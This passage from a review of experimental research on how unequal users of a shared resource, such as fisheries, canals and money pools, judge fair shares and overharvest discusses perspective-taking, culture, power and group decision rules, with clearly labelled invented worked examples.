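One possible reason is that the commercial association's profits in the exercise depended less on the resource, so its representatives had less to lose from a smaller stock. Some may have taken a large harvest because it was profitable, whether or not they thought it was fair. Another possibility is that most of them had similar views or took similar amounts, which would make any relationship between the two hard to detect. Neither explanation is evidence that biased fairness judgments drove the largest harvests.

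The relationship also disappeared when the researchers compared whole groups, whose combined harvest affects the fish stock. Groups with a higher egocentrism index did not harvest significantly more, but groups whose members expected larger harvests from one another did.

The exception for the large association may help explain the result for groups. Suppose its harvest has a standard deviation of 400 tons across groups, the other three harvests have standard deviations of 150 tons each, and all four vary independently. The large association would then account for 70 percent of the variation in group totals, so fairness judgments would explain only 30 percent even if they completely determined the other three harvests. There were at most 31 groups, and fewer had given fairness judgments beforehand, so a moderate relationship could easily go undetected. The lack of a group-level result is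 therefore weak evidence that egocentrism has no effect, but the experiment never linked a higher group egocentrism index to a larger combined harvest.

Expectations predicted the combined harvest, but this does not show that they caused it. Members of a group had heard the same discussion and may have judged correctly what the others would do. If everyone predicted perfectly, the expectations in a group would add up to exactly three times its harvest, because each member's harvest would be counted in the expectations of the three others. Expectations and harvests would then be perfectly correlated even if nobody based their own harvest on what they expected. People who plan to take a lot may also expect others to do the same, in which case their plans shape their expectations.

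The later study with managers gives a further reason for caution. Kopelman and colleagues analysed 181 managers who represented the less powerful, recreational side. After the discussion, these managers chose to harvest 15 percent less on average than they had planned before it, but they expected the powerful commercial association to take about 4 percent more than they had first predicted. The correlation between the two changes was zero, so the managers did not cut their harvests because they had come to expect more restraint from the strongest party. This does not directly contradict the 1996 result, because the managers' study analysed changes rather than amounts, and only expectations about the commercial association.

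The correlation between egocentrism and harvest within three roles still holds. It could arise because people act on biased fairness judgments, or because people who want a large catch both call it fair and take it. In their 2002 review, Kopelman and colleagues accordingly wrote only that overharvesting was positively correlated with egocentrism. A causal test would have to change people's fairness judgments without changing their profits, for example by giving randomly chosen groups a neutral expert's opinion on the proper shares.

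### Fairness judgments after discussion

The average gap between what members claimed and what others would give them was about 8 percentage points in groups that answered before the discussion and 3 points in groups that answered only afterwards. Members therefore seem to have moved toward a shared view of fairness as they talked. Kopelman and colleagues suggest in their 2002 review that this may be one reason communication increases cooperation.

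Psychologists had by then narrowed the possible reasons why discussion increases cooperation to two. Talking might give people a sense of belonging to a group, or it might lead them to make promises. Kerr and Kaufman-Gilliland's experiment supported the second explanation. It varied how much difference each person's cooperation made, whether people could talk, and whether their choices were anonymous, but not whether they had unequal claims. It therefore does not rule out a third benefit of discussion for unequal users, who have to agree on what each should take before a promise to take a fair share means anything definite.

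The 1996 experiment compared answers before and after a discussion, and something other than the discussion may have changed them. Thirty more minutes to think about the case might have moderated some views. Participants may also have adopted the division they had just agreed on as their definition of fairness, as may have happened in Thompson and Loewenstein's salary negotiations. To separate these effects, the experiment would have needed groups that spent the same half hour thinking about the case without talking.

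A lower index also does not show which users reduced their claims. In the invented group, the index would fall from 1.20 to 1.10 if the trawlers reduced their claim from 50 percent to the 40 percent that everyone else would give them. It would fall by the same amount if the trawlers still claimed 50 percent but the inshore boats reduced their claim from 35 percent to 30 and the charter boats from 20 to 15. The second outcome would do less to protect the fish if the trawlers were catching too many.

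The 2002 review describes experiments by Massey and colleagues on how people judge someone who breaks the rules of a shared resource and offers a justification. When the offender had more power, others judged the act more favourably in public, but not in private. When the offender also had high status, such as a doctorate in resource management, private judgments became more favourable too. Public agreement may therefore overstate how far weaker users accept a powerful user's case, so asking people individually, as the fishery exercise does, is the better measure.

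Even a real reduction in bias might not reduce the harvest. Asymmetric groups took 3,436 tons although the index after discussion was only 1.09. The harvest could even increase. Caruso, Epley and Bazerman (2006) warn in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Perspective Taking in Groups* that people who consider others' perspectives may judge less egocentrically but expect more selfishness from others and behave more selfishly themselves.

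The managers' average reduction of 15 percent is better evidence that harvests fall after discussion, because it compares each person's final harvest with their own earlier plan. But the standard deviation was 47 percentage points, so many managers must have cut their harvest by much more than the average, while others raised it. The form of communication may also matter. The 2002 review cites a prisoner's dilemma study in which people cooperated more after talking face to face than after emailing when the task was complex, but not when it was simple. The fishery exercise was complex and its participants met in person, so a written exchange might have had less effect.

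### The symmetric groups came later

The claim that unequal positions increase both egocentrism and overharvesting depends on comparing the asymmetric groups with the symmetric ones. The researchers ran the symmetric groups later, so they did not assign students at random to the two kinds of group. Differences in students' attitudes, negotiating experience or knowledge of fisheries, which random assignment would tend to balance out, could therefore have contributed to the results. A later class might also have included more cooperative people, or had a teacher who put more emphasis on joint gains.

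Such differences probably don't account for all of the 822 tons. But a modest difference between classes could produce the 0.09 gap in the index, which amounts to only about 2 percentage points in the average member's claim. This possibility affects the comparison of symmetric and asymmetric groups much more than the correlations within roles, which don't involve the symmetric groups.

Random assignment would also not have isolated fairness as the cause, because making users unequal changes their incentives. Suppose every extra ton earns $100 for the association that catches it and costs the four associations a total of $240 in lost future catches. If they share this loss equally, each association bears $60 of it and nets $40 from an extra ton it catches. If the large association bears only $30 of the loss and the others $70 each, the large association nets $70 from each extra ton it catches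 and the others net $30. The association that can catch the most then has a stronger incentive to catch more, so the total harvest could rise even if all four agreed exactly on what was fair.

Other research suggests that unequal power harms groups for reasons besides biased fairness judgments. In a 1993 experiment that Kopelman and colleagues describe in their 2002 review, Mannix gave the divisions of an imaginary company either equal or unequal percentages of profit. Groups with unequal power used their resources less efficiently, took more effort to reach agreement, and more often began by dividing resources among only some of their members. Their members were more likely to see the group as competitive and to pursue their own gains. Inefficient use is different from overuse, since small coalitions can waste a resource by shutting others out. But a competitive outlook could also lead people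 to overfish. It would fit the asymmetric groups' large harvests at least as well as the difference in the index does, since the index was only 0.09 higher in those groups than in the symmetric ones.

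## Culture, perspective-taking and the gap between judging and taking, 2002 onwards

The 1996 experiment did not show whether people would harvest less if their fairness judgments were less biased. Some researchers have since compared countries, because people who grow up with different ideas about rank and group loyalty may divide a scarce resource differently. Others tried to weaken the bias by having participants think about the other users before deciding. These participants called a smaller share fair for themselves but took a larger one.

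### Japanese and American groups

Wade-Benzoni and colleagues (2002), in *Cognitions and behavior in asymmetric social dilemmas*, compared groups of decision makers from Japan, which they described as collectivist and hierarchical, with groups from the United States, which they described as individualist and egalitarian. As they had predicted, the Japanese groups cooperated more, expected more cooperation from others, and were more likely to resolve the dilemma by equal division.

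Overuse depends less on which rule people use to divide a resource than on whether they all use the same one, as the earlier example of four fishing groups illustrates. A widely shared preference for equal division could therefore protect a fishery, although the group claiming 2,000 tons would get a third less than under proportional division. This preference may seem odd in a hierarchical culture, where people might be expected to leave the largest user with the largest share.

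The Japanese groups may have been more cooperative for reasons other than agreement on a rule. They also expected more cooperation, and in 1996 expectations had predicted a group's total harvest, while egocentrism had not. The groups may also have differed in other ways, because researchers cannot assign nationality at random.

Communication changed expectations more in the American groups than in the Japanese ones, possibly because the Japanese participants already expected cooperation and had less room to become more optimistic. If so, discussion should help most among users who begin by distrusting one another.

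### What managers did with power

Kopelman (2009), in *The effect of culture and power on cooperation in commons dilemmas*, studied managers from executive MBA programmes in Germany, Hong Kong, Israel and the United States. Some had a role with high economic power and others a role with low power. Israeli managers were more likely than German or American ones to take more when they had high power. Hong Kong managers with high power voluntarily took less.

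Power therefore has no fixed effect on harvests. Kopelman and colleagues (2016) suggest that some people see power as a licence to pursue their own goals, while others see it as a responsibility. A researcher who ran the exercise in only one country could easily mistake the local attitude for a general one.

The 2016 study looked instead at the 181 managers in low-power roles, of whom 65 were from the United States, 50 from Hong Kong, 34 from Germany and 32 from Israel. The researchers classed Hong Kong and Israel as the more hierarchical cultures, and Hong Kong and Germany as the more collectivist ones. They predicted that managers from Hong Kong, the only place in both categories, would respond most to the person in power. The results supported this prediction. How much low-power managers from Hong Kong cooperated after the discussion depended on the high-power manager's culture.

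This finding comes from small samples. If the 50 Hong Kong managers had faced high-power managers from the other three cultures in equal numbers, each subgroup would have had about 17 managers. If their changes in harvest varied as much as those of the whole sample (a standard deviation of 47 percentage points), two subgroups would have to differ by about 32 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The two studies also aren't independent, because the 2009 article used part of the same data, collected between 1999 and 2002. All the programmes taught in English, so their students may have had more international experience than most managers in their countries.

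Kopelman and colleagues explain such results with a "logic of appropriateness", in which people ask what someone like them should do in a given situation, and the answer depends on their culture as well as their role. The answer could affect both what share they consider fair and how much of that share they are willing to take. A powerful manager in Hong Kong who took less may have thought a smaller share was fair, or may have thought a large share was fair but considered it improper to take it all.

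### Smaller claims, larger harvests

In *When perspective taking increases taking*, Epley, Caruso and Bazerman (2006) reported a series of experiments in which they led some participants to consider other group members' thoughts and perspectives. These participants judged a smaller share to be fair for themselves than other participants did, but in competitive settings they took more. The researchers called this reactive egoism because they concluded that people were reacting to the selfishness they had come to expect from others.

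According to *The Darker Side of Perspective Taking*, from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, participants in the self-focused condition were asked only how much it would be fair for them to take. Those in the other-focused condition were asked to think about what would be fair for the others, then write down a fair amount for every party, including themselves.

One experiment used a cookie-baking contest with a limited supply of high-quality chocolate chips. Other-focused participants named a smaller fair share of the chips than self-focused participants did, but took more chips than they did. Unlike a fish stock, the chips could not renew themselves, so the experiment tested how people divide a fixed supply. Participants also had a motive that most fishing crews lack, since taking more chips might make a rival's cookies worse.

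Another experiment, which Epley describes in *Be Mindwise*, was much closer to the 1996 exercise. In groups of four, people represented different fishing interests in a dispute over North Atlantic cod. Everyone saw the information needed to keep the stock going, how much each party could catch, and what other fishing each could turn to if the cod disappeared. They discussed a fair solution for 25 minutes, and then each person privately decided how much to catch the following year. Participants in the control condition simply chose an amount, while those in the perspective-taking condition first considered how much each of the other three would think it was fair to harvest. The perspective-takers behaved more selfishly and did the most damage to the stock.

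Epley's claim that perspective-taking "collapsed the ecosystem the fastest" is a projection from the catches participants chose for a single year. Over several seasons, they might have cut back as the stock shrank, or taken even more in response to one another's large catches.

These experiments come close to the causal test that the 1996 study lacked. The instructions changed people's fairness judgments without changing how much they could earn from a given catch. But they also changed what people expected of one another, and the two changes could affect the harvest in opposite directions. A simple equation shows how:

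harvest = fair share + *r* × excess expected from the others.

The excess is how much more a person expects the others to take than those others would themselves call fair, and *r* is the fraction of that excess that the person matches. Considering the others lowers the fair share but raises the expected excess. The harvest rises if the matched part of the excess grows by more than the fair share falls.

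The following invented figures are for four identical users who match 30 percent of the excess they expect. The sustainable total is 2,500 tons.

| | Self-focused | Other-focused |
|---|---|---|
| Share each user calls fair | 700 tons | 650 tons |
| Excess each expects from the other three together | 200 tons | 600 tons |
| Each user's harvest | 760 tons | 830 tons |
| Total of the shares called fair | 2,800 tons | 2,600 tons |
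| Total harvest | 3,040 tons | 3,320 tons |

The other-focused users' claims exceed the sustainable total by only 100 tons, compared with 300 for the self-focused users, but they catch 280 tons more than the self-focused users do. A researcher who measured only the fairness judgments would wrongly conclude that the other-focused users had nearly solved the problem.

The equation also fits the seemingly contradictory 1996 result that, within three of the four roles, people with more egocentric judgments took more. If two people in the same role expect the same from others, the one who claims more will take more. But an instruction that lowers everyone's claims may not lower their harvests, because it may also change what they expect from others.

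### Why considering others made people take more

Epley and colleagues' explanation is that thinking about other people's perspectives makes people expect others to act selfishly when the setting is competitive. Someone who imagines what a trawler owner considers fair may conclude that the owner will want a great deal, and that holding back would leave more fish for the trawlers.

Epley adds that these expectations are often wrong, because people use stereotypes to imagine others, and fishers believe others are more selfish than those others really are. But the belief can be nearly self-fulfilling. In the invented example, each other-focused user expects the other three to take 600 tons more than they consider fair. The three take 540 tons more, because they are reacting to the same suspicion, so each user would find the suspicion largely confirmed at the end of the season. The belief would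 be badly wrong only about people who had not done the same exercise.

Other explanations could produce a similar reversal. After naming a modest share, people might feel that they had shown enough concern for the others and could now look after themselves. Or thinking about everyone's position might help them understand that they gain from a larger catch. The best evidence against the first explanation is that Epley and colleagues found a weaker reversal in cooperative settings, where naming a modest share should give people the same excuse. The second is harder to rule out, because a cooperative setting may give people less to gain from taking more, so understanding the incentives better would also have less effect there.

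A direct test would be to give people reliable information about how much the others would take. If expectations cause the reversal, considering the others' perspectives should then leave harvests unchanged or lower them. If it still raised harvests, something other than expectations would have to be the cause.

Reactive egoism can occur only if some people would otherwise have held back. In a dilemma where taking more is always more profitable, someone who cares only about profit will take more whether or not others seem selfish. The change must come from people who are willing to restrain themselves as long as the others do too. If that is right, asking users to imagine one another's views could most weaken restraint among the people who had been protecting the stock.

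Epley recommends asking people for their views instead of imagining them. In an experiment with 104 couples, people who simply predicted their partner's answers to 20 attitude questions were off by an average of 1.5 points on a 0-to-10 scale. Those who first put themselves in their partner's place were off by 1.7 points. Asking their partner the questions first cut the error nearly in half compared with simply predicting.

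The advice may not transfer well to a fishery. Spouses had no reason to mislead each other about whether they like to pay cash, but a fishing association may gain by promising restraint and then taking more. The participants in the cod experiment had also just talked for 25 minutes and could have asked what the others considered fair, yet imagining the others' views afterwards still made them more selfish. Talking may therefore be of limited use unless people can believe what the others say.

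### When the reversal weakens

Later research on negotiation supports the distinction between competitive and cooperative settings. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Dark Side of Empathy* describes an experiment in which Pierce and colleagues asked 70 MBA students to recall someone they had competed or cooperated with and imagine negotiating with that person. Some thought about their own approach, while others took the other person's perspective. Across a series of experiments, taking a competitor's perspective encouraged unethical behaviour, from underhand bargaining tactics to deceiving a partner, whereas in cooperative settings it could encourage concern for the other person.

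That experiment divided 70 students among four conditions, with fewer than 20 in each, and the students only imagined a negotiation. It therefore adds little to the evidence about harvests. But it varied the relationship while keeping the request to take another person's perspective, which makes it less likely that the request itself leads people to act selfishly.

Competitive bargaining does not always produce a reversal. *Measured but Not Induced Perspective-taking Predicts Success in Coalition Formation* describes experiments in which players had to find partners to share money with. Players told to take the others' perspectives made initial proposals to more people, and their offers were more generous. In the first experiment, this did not make them more likely to end up in a coalition or increase their earnings. The researchers thought that advice given to the other players might have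 made those players more selfish and hidden a benefit of perspective-taking.

The need to find a partner could explain the generous offers in coalition bargaining. A player who demands too much may find no partner and earn nothing, so thinking about what others want gives the player a reason to offer them more. A fisher who decides privately how much to catch does not need anyone's consent. If this difference matters, requiring the other users to approve each quota might make perspective-taking useful again, although these experiments did not test this.

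People sometimes respond to selfish users with restraint. In experiments where participants shared a simulated fishery with computer-programmed fishers, they harvested sustainably when the programmed fishers did. When the programmed fishers took too much, most participants who valued power and wealth still sustained the stock, and those who cared less about power and wealth sacrificed even more of their own catch. These participants depended on the same stock over time, which may have made restraint more attractive to them than it was to people choosing a single year's catch. Expecting others to overfish can be a reason to take more before the fish are gone or to take less so that some remain.

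### Credit for joint work

In a companion paper, *The Costs and Benefits of Undoing Egocentric Responsibility Assessments in Groups*, Caruso, Epley and Bazerman (2006) studied judgments of contribution, one possible source of exaggerated fair shares. They surveyed authors of academic articles and received 197 replies. Some authors estimated only their own share of the work, while others first thought about each coauthor and then estimated everyone's share. After adjusting for the number of authors and each person's place in the list, they found that considering coauthors lowered a person's own claim by about 4.5 percentage points.

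People exaggerate their claims partly because they tend to think of the others as a single group. Considering each person separately brings their individual contributions to mind. The researchers excluded articles with only two authors because a single coauthor is already an individual. The method should therefore change claims less in a dispute between two sides, such as Thompson and Loewenstein's wage negotiation, than in a fishery with many users.

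Considering the other members of a group first can make people claim too little for themselves. In another experiment, 34 groups of four each wrote an essay together, with two members writing 15 sentences each and the other two writing 5 each. Members who estimated only their own contribution claimed 25.6 percent on average, or about 102 percent for the whole group. They barely exaggerated, probably because everyone had watched everyone else write. Members who first considered the others claimed 21.0 percent on average, for a group total of 84 percent, which was 16 points too low.

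This matters for interpreting the chocolate chip and cod results. Other-focused participants may have named a smaller fair share because they had corrected a bias, but listing every party's share may also have made their own look large. A number prompted by the format of a question may have little effect on what people do next.

Considering the others also affected how people felt about the group, depending on how much they had done. Members of the essay groups rated their enjoyment from 1 to 7:

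| | Considered only their own work | Considered everyone's work |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote 15 sentences | 4.15 | 3.65 |
| Wrote 5 sentences | 3.65 | 5.12 |

Caruso and colleagues stress that, after considering everyone's work, the people who contributed most enjoyed the project less than those who contributed least. They see this as a drawback because a group has most reason to keep its biggest contributors. But most of the change came from those who contributed least. Among people who considered the others' work, average enjoyment was half a point lower for those who wrote 15 sentences and nearly one and a half points higher for those who wrote 5. Averaged over everyone, considering the others made the project more enjoyable.

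The resentment was stronger in cooperative groups, where everyone shares the reward however much they contributed. Reactive egoism is weaker in such groups, so making a group more cooperative may reduce one harmful effect of perspective-taking and strengthen another. In a fishery, an association that had made the deepest cuts might lose interest in another agreement after seeing its neighbours' smaller cuts, though neither paper tested this.

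### Deciding for strangers

These experiments leave open whether people in a dispute who call a large share fair believe it or are just taking a negotiating position. In *Egocentric Norm Adoption*, Neuber tried to separate these possibilities by looking at choices from which people had nothing to gain.

In Neuber's experiment, people decided how to divide points between two others. Each decision involved a conflict between two fairness norms, each of which favoured one of the recipients. Participants also received points from other people's decisions, and the experimenter randomly assigned which of the two norms would benefit them in that role. Their own decisions affected only members of other groups, so they could never increase their own points. They still tended to follow the norm that benefited them as recipients.

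People were randomly assigned to their positions, so existing differences in their values cannot explain the result. Bargaining cannot explain it either, because the deciders had no opponent to persuade. Neuber concludes that personal interest shapes people's sincere judgments about which norm matters more.

Neuber's participants carried their preference for norms that suited their own position over to decisions between strangers, which also makes a simple double standard less likely as a general explanation of self-favouring judgments. People with a double standard hold others to a principle from which they excuse themselves. They have no reason to excuse either of two strangers, so their own position should not affect how they decide between them. Some participants might have chosen the norm they hoped others would apply to them, even though nobody could see their choice. That reasoning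 would be muddled, but it would not be a pretence meant to win more points.

A sincere preference for the fairness rule that suits one's own position can still have a modest effect on total claims. Suppose four fishing associations have proportional shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, and everyone favours either proportional or equal division. Proportional division suits the two larger associations, and equal division suits the two smaller ones. If 60 percent of the people representing each association favour the rule that suits it and the rest favour the other, the associations will claim 34, 28, 23 and 19 percent on average. These claims add up to 104 percent, or 2,600 tons from a stock that can sustain a catch of 2,500.

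If everyone favoured the rule that suited them, the total would be 120 percent. In 1996, Wade-Benzoni and colleagues measured a slightly higher total, 123 percent, in asymmetric groups before discussion. More extreme rules, such as equal-loss division, could raise the total above 120 percent.

A sincere bias can still do harm, and whether a bias is sincere affects which remedies could work. Paying people to report their honest opinion should reduce a pretended bias but not a sincere one. Removing their personal stake could reduce both, if this happens before they form an opinion. An association might be more willing to accept an even-handed rule before it knows what quota the rule will give it. Thompson and Loewenstein's salary dispute suggested that giving people more information is a less dependable remedy.

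### Acting on a fairness judgment

Even a sincere judgment may not guide behaviour. In *When Do Fair Beliefs Influence Bargaining Behavior*, Buchan, Croson and Johnson studied people in Japan and the United States who played a repeated ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither gets anything. They compared cases where buyers' or sellers' beliefs about fairness supported their self-interest with cases where the two conflicted. Beliefs predicted how people bargained when those beliefs matched self-interest.

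This could help explain why the other-focused participants made modest claims but did not limit their harvests. A user who believes a large share is fair may feel entitled to take it, while one persuaded that only a small share is fair may ignore that belief when acting on it would mean giving up too much. Weakening the bias would then remove some people's justification for a large harvest without giving them a strong reason to take a small one. But this explains only why harvests might not fall. Epley and colleagues found that they rose, so the expectation that others would be selfish, or some other influence, must have pushed them up.

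The way researchers ask about fairness can exaggerate the gap between judging and taking. Rustichini and Villeval (2014) argue that understanding social behaviour requires measuring both judgments and actions. For the ultimatum game and two other games, they asked people to judge the fairness of every possible division between two hypothetical players. Each person could therefore indicate a range of fair divisions instead of a single amount. They treat a wide range as a sign of moral vagueness.

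A fishing representative who considers anything from 600 to 850 tons fair might write down 650 when asked for one number and later take 830. The representative would then appear to have exceeded their own standard by 180 tons, although the harvest is within the range they consider fair. Thinking about the other users might lead someone to name a figure nearer the bottom of the range, while suspicion of those users leads the same person to take an amount nearer the top. The reversal that Epley and colleagues found could therefore occur even if people never took more than they considered fair. To test this, researchers would need to ask people for both the most appropriate share and the largest share they consider fair, then compare both with the harvest.

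## Unequal users with money or fish at stake, 1994 to 2026

The catches in the fishing exercises described so far were hypothetical. People may hold back less when restraint costs them money, so experimenters have also let unequal users earn cash from a shared resource. Unequal groups often lose more of the resource than equal ones, although some agree on a rule and follow it. The experimenters mostly recorded what players took, proposed or said to one another, not what share each player privately considered fair, so the overuse still has several possible explanations.

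### Agreeing on a total and on a rule

In *The role of communication in resolving commons dilemmas*, Hackett, Schlager and Walker (1994) studied whether discussion still protects a resource when users have different capacities. These users must agree on how much to take in total and on how to divide that amount.

The payoffs of a standard game indicate how much disagreement over the division could reduce a group's earnings. *Appropriating the Commons* (Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, 2002) describes a game in which each player receives a fixed sum plus 18*x* − 0.25*xX*, where *x* is the number of units the player withdraws and *X* is the group's total. Leaving out the fixed sums, the group earns 18*X* − 0.25*X*², which reaches its maximum of 324 when the group withdraws 36 units.

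Suppose, with invented capacities, that four players can withdraw up to 12 units each and four others up to 4.

| What players do | Each large user | Each small user | Group total | Group earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All follow equal division | 5 | 4 | 36 | 324 |
| All follow proportional division | 6.75 | 2.25 | 36 | 324 |
| All follow equal-loss division | 8.5 | 0.5 | 36 | 324 |
| Each follows the rule that suits it best | 8.5 | 4 | 50 | 275 |
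| Each maximises its own earnings | 11.2 | 4 | 60.8 | 170 |

This group loses 15 percent of its possible earnings when members follow conflicting fairness rules, and 47 percent when they act out of self-interest. Disagreement about three reasonable rules therefore doesn't explain a loss of half the possible earnings. According to Falk and colleagues, identical players who could not talk withdrew about as much as selfish players would.

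Their own model explains why discussion helps, without any biased fairness judgments. Some players care only about money. Others dislike unequal earnings, and their satisfaction is

own earnings − α × average amount by which others are ahead − β × average amount by which others are behind,

where both averages run over all the other players, and α is at least as large as β because people mind being behind more than being ahead. Players with a high enough β will hold back if the rest do, and talking helps them settle on that outcome.

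The model treats equal earnings as the fair result. Falk and colleagues think this is natural in a laboratory, where strangers receive their roles by lot. It is less natural when players have paid for their roles, as in one treatment run by Hackett and colleagues, who auctioned the large capacities. In another treatment they assigned the large capacities at random, and in both treatments everyone knew everyone else's capacity. A player who bought a large capacity has a stronger case for higher earnings than one who received it by lot, because the buyer can argue for a return on the investment. In a third treatment, capacities were again random but players had incomplete and unequal information, which would make it harder to check one another's claims.

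Hackett and colleagues warn that conflict over how to divide the resource can cause self-government to fail. Their treatments varied how players got their capacities and what players knew, but did not vary players' views of what was fair. A breakdown in talks could come from biased judgments or from hard bargaining by people who would privately accept less.

### Bosses and kings

Unequal power can do damage even when users don't have to agree on anything. In *Bosses and Kings*, Cox, Ostrom and Walker (2011) gave groups of four students a common fund of $120. Players received $1 for every $3 they took out, and the four shared whatever was left equally. Taking $3 therefore earned a player a net 25 cents, because the player's share of the remainder fell by 75 cents, and it cost each of the other three 75 cents. A group earned $120 if nobody took anything and $40 if everyone took the $30 limit.

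In the basic version, all four players decided at once. In the "boss" version, three decided first and the fourth saw the result before choosing, under the same $30 limit. A "king" also moved last but could take everything that remained. Researchers have since put language-model agents in the same roles. Each group played only once, and the fund did not grow back, so the game measures wasted value, not the collapse of a renewable stock.

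Moving last made little difference by itself. The amounts left in the common fund did not differ significantly between the 9 basic groups and the 8 groups with a boss. The amounts were much lower in the 19 groups with a king. The three ordinary players left an average of $13.41 each out of the $30 they could have taken, so about $70 remained when the king's turn came. Kings took about $48 of it, $18.16 more than the limit for everyone else. Based on these averages, a group with a king earned about $55, not far above the $40 minimum.

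The ordinary players also took more when there was a king. A sense of entitlement is not needed to explain this, because if the king is likely to take whatever they leave, only the king benefits when they take less.

The kings' behaviour is harder to explain by self-interest alone. Cox and colleagues also ran a version with the same possible earnings, in which players started with $10 each and could contribute to a shared fund that tripled every contribution. A selfish king would have emptied the fund in both versions, but in the contribution version kings took only 63 cents on average. The averages imply that groups in this version earned about $71.

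Cox and colleagues attribute the difference to reciprocity. Money was in the contribution fund because others had given something up, and people tend to repay generosity. In the common fund, the money was there from the start, and the others had only taken some of it out.

Self-favouring fairness judgments could produce the same pattern, because people more easily feel entitled to money that belonged to nobody than to money that three others have just contributed. Cox and colleagues did not ask kings what they thought was fair, so their data cannot distinguish between the two explanations. After noticing the large difference, they doubled the number of king groups to check that it was not due to chance in a small sample.

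### Upstream and downstream

Upstream farmers on a canal often need the farmers below them to help maintain it, whereas a king needs nothing from the other players after they have moved. In *Environmental variability and collective action*, Anderies, Janssen and colleagues (2012) built this dependence into a game for 21 groups of five students, with each group's members placed in order along a simulated canal.

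Each game had 20 rounds. In each round, players exchanged text messages for 40 seconds and then decided how many of their 10 tokens, worth 5 cents each, to invest in the canal. In the first ten rounds, the canal's condition fell by 25 points each round, and every token invested restored one point. Below 46 points, the canal carried no water. Players then had 50 seconds to open and close their gates. Players upstream got the water first.

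A full canal delivered 1,500 cubic feet of water per round. A player who received 300 cubic feet earned 15 tokens, and one who received 500 earned the maximum of 20. Equal division among the five players earned the group 75 tokens. If upstream players instead kept their gates open until they had earned the maximum, the five would earn 20, 20, 19, 0 and 0 tokens, or 59 in all. Taking the maximum upstream reduced the group's income directly and also gave the two players at the bottom no reason to pay for repairs.

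Anderies and colleagues calculated that selfish players would average 57.5 tokens a round over the first ten rounds, including tokens they did not invest, and that fully cooperative players would average 97.8. Actual groups averaged between 75 and 79. The two players furthest downstream invested less than the others and still earned less in total.

Groups with more unequal harvests in the first ten rounds also earned less in the next ten, when the experimenters made either the water supply or the canal's decay irregular. An increase of 0.1 in the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 to 1, was associated with about 6 fewer tokens per round.

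The least successful group in those later rounds never agreed on a workable arrangement. Its fourth player invested nothing from the beginning and said in the chat that keeping the 10 tokens, worth 50 cents, was enough. The fifth player received almost no water, complained more and more, and contributed nothing in several rounds. By round 14 the canal carried no water, and the group never restored it.

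The most successful group faced the same irregular water supply. Its members quickly agreed to invest 5 tokens each, exactly enough to offset the usual decay, and to leave water for those downstream. In most rounds their harvests were equal. Unequal positions did not prevent these players from finding a simple rule and keeping to it.

One of the failures had little to do with fairness. In a treatment with severe damage to the canal, the lowest-earning group concluded after discussion that investing nothing was the best strategy. Its members had answered 27 percent of questions about the game correctly, compared with an average of 55 percent for groups in that treatment.

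An earlier version of the game, with only six groups in its main experiment, suggested that upstream players hold back voluntarily and that downstream players respond by investing. *Coordination and cooperation in asymmetric commons dilemmas* (Jarke-Neuert, 2023) repeated the game in another laboratory, with the analysis planned in advance, and found a stronger pattern of the same kind.

Upstream users can also show restraint out of self-interest. In *Field experiments on irrigation dilemmas*, upstream villagers took more than an equal share but left enough for those downstream. Janssen, Anderies and Cardenas (2011), in *Head-enders as stationary bandits in asymmetric commons*, compare such players to a bandit who stays in one place and so has reason not to ruin his victims. A player who leaves water only to keep the canal in repair may still believe a larger share would be fair.

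Anderies and colleagues suggest that players regarded unequal water use as unfair. They inferred this from earnings and chat messages and did not separately ask each player to name a fair share. An upstream player and a downstream player could have disagreed about what was fair, or agreed while the upstream player took extra water anyway.

### Deciding alone, by the median or by vote

Nockur, Arndt and colleagues (2020), in *Collective choice fosters sustainable resource management in the presence of asymmetric opportunities*, came closer to recording how people would divide a resource. They had 248 participants in Germany play in groups of four, drawing units worth 1 cent each from a pool of 160. Whatever a group left doubled before the next period, up to the original 160. A group could therefore take half of a full pool, or 12.5 percent per person, and the pool would fully refill.

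In 26 groups, each member could take up to a quarter of the pool. In the other 36, two advantaged members could take up to a third each and two disadvantaged members up to a sixth. Every group played six periods under each of three systems:

- Individual choice: all members decided privately how much to take.
- Median choice: each member proposed an amount, and everyone received the median of the four proposals.
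- Majority voting: each member proposed a complete division of the harvest, and a proposal took effect if it won at least three votes. Otherwise, members chose individually.

Over the first five periods of individual choice, each advantaged member took 17.4 percent of the pool per period and each disadvantaged member took 12.9 percent. At these rates, a group takes nearly 61 percent per period, about a fifth more than the sustainable total. In a preliminary test, two-thirds of all participants had preferred outcomes that benefit others, so the overuse did not come from an unusually selfish sample.

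These harvests are close to what self-favouring fairness rules would produce. Dividing the sustainable total in proportion to members' limits would give the advantaged 16.7 percent each and the disadvantaged 8.3. Equal division would give everyone 12.5. If each group followed the rule that favours it, the advantaged would take 16.7 percent each and the disadvantaged 12.5, both less than a percentage point below the actual figures.

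But the advantaged members may simply have been greedy and able to take more. If so, the disadvantaged members also wanted to take more than 12.9 percent, but restrained themselves or ran into their lower limit in some periods.

Under majority voting, even the proposals that lost in unequal groups had an average harvest of 12.51 percent per person, almost exactly the sustainable rate. They differed mainly in how they divided the harvest, and tended to give more to advantaged members. People in these groups therefore seem to have disagreed more about the shares than about the total. If advantaged members made most of the unequal proposals, that would be good evidence that they made claims in their own favour, though not that they sincerely thought those claims fair. Nockur and colleagues did not separate the proposals by proposer, but they published their data, so other researchers could check.

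When a proposal won, members took an average of 11.9 percent of the pool each, a rate at which a pool below its maximum grows slightly. When no proposal won, they took 15.4 percent each, enough to shrink the pool by almost a quarter in one period. Groups reached a decision in just over half of the periods, and unequal groups did so less often. More cooperative groups may have found it easier to agree, so the vote itself may not explain the whole difference.

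Median choice did not depend on agreement. It gave everyone the same amount, which reduced the advantaged members' harvest by about 4 percentage points. Their total earnings over the five periods did not change significantly because the pool stayed larger. Disadvantaged members earned about 20 units more.

After each system, participants rated their satisfaction and the fairness of the process on a seven-point scale. The combined rating averaged 4.1 for individual choice, 4.8 for majority voting and 5.0 for median choice. Advantaged members rated individual choice about 0.6 points higher than disadvantaged members did, so people's position affected their ratings. But even advantaged members rated median choice higher than individual choice, although median choice took away their larger harvests. The scale also included satisfaction with one's income and had no question about what share anyone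 should get, so it cannot show whether egocentric judgments of fair shares caused the overuse.

In the sixth period, which everyone knew was the last, 12 groups under median choice and 15 under majority voting, the two collective systems, emptied the pool, compared with 5 under individual choice. This made sense in the game because leftover units were worth nothing. So the groups' earlier restraint depended on there being more periods to come.

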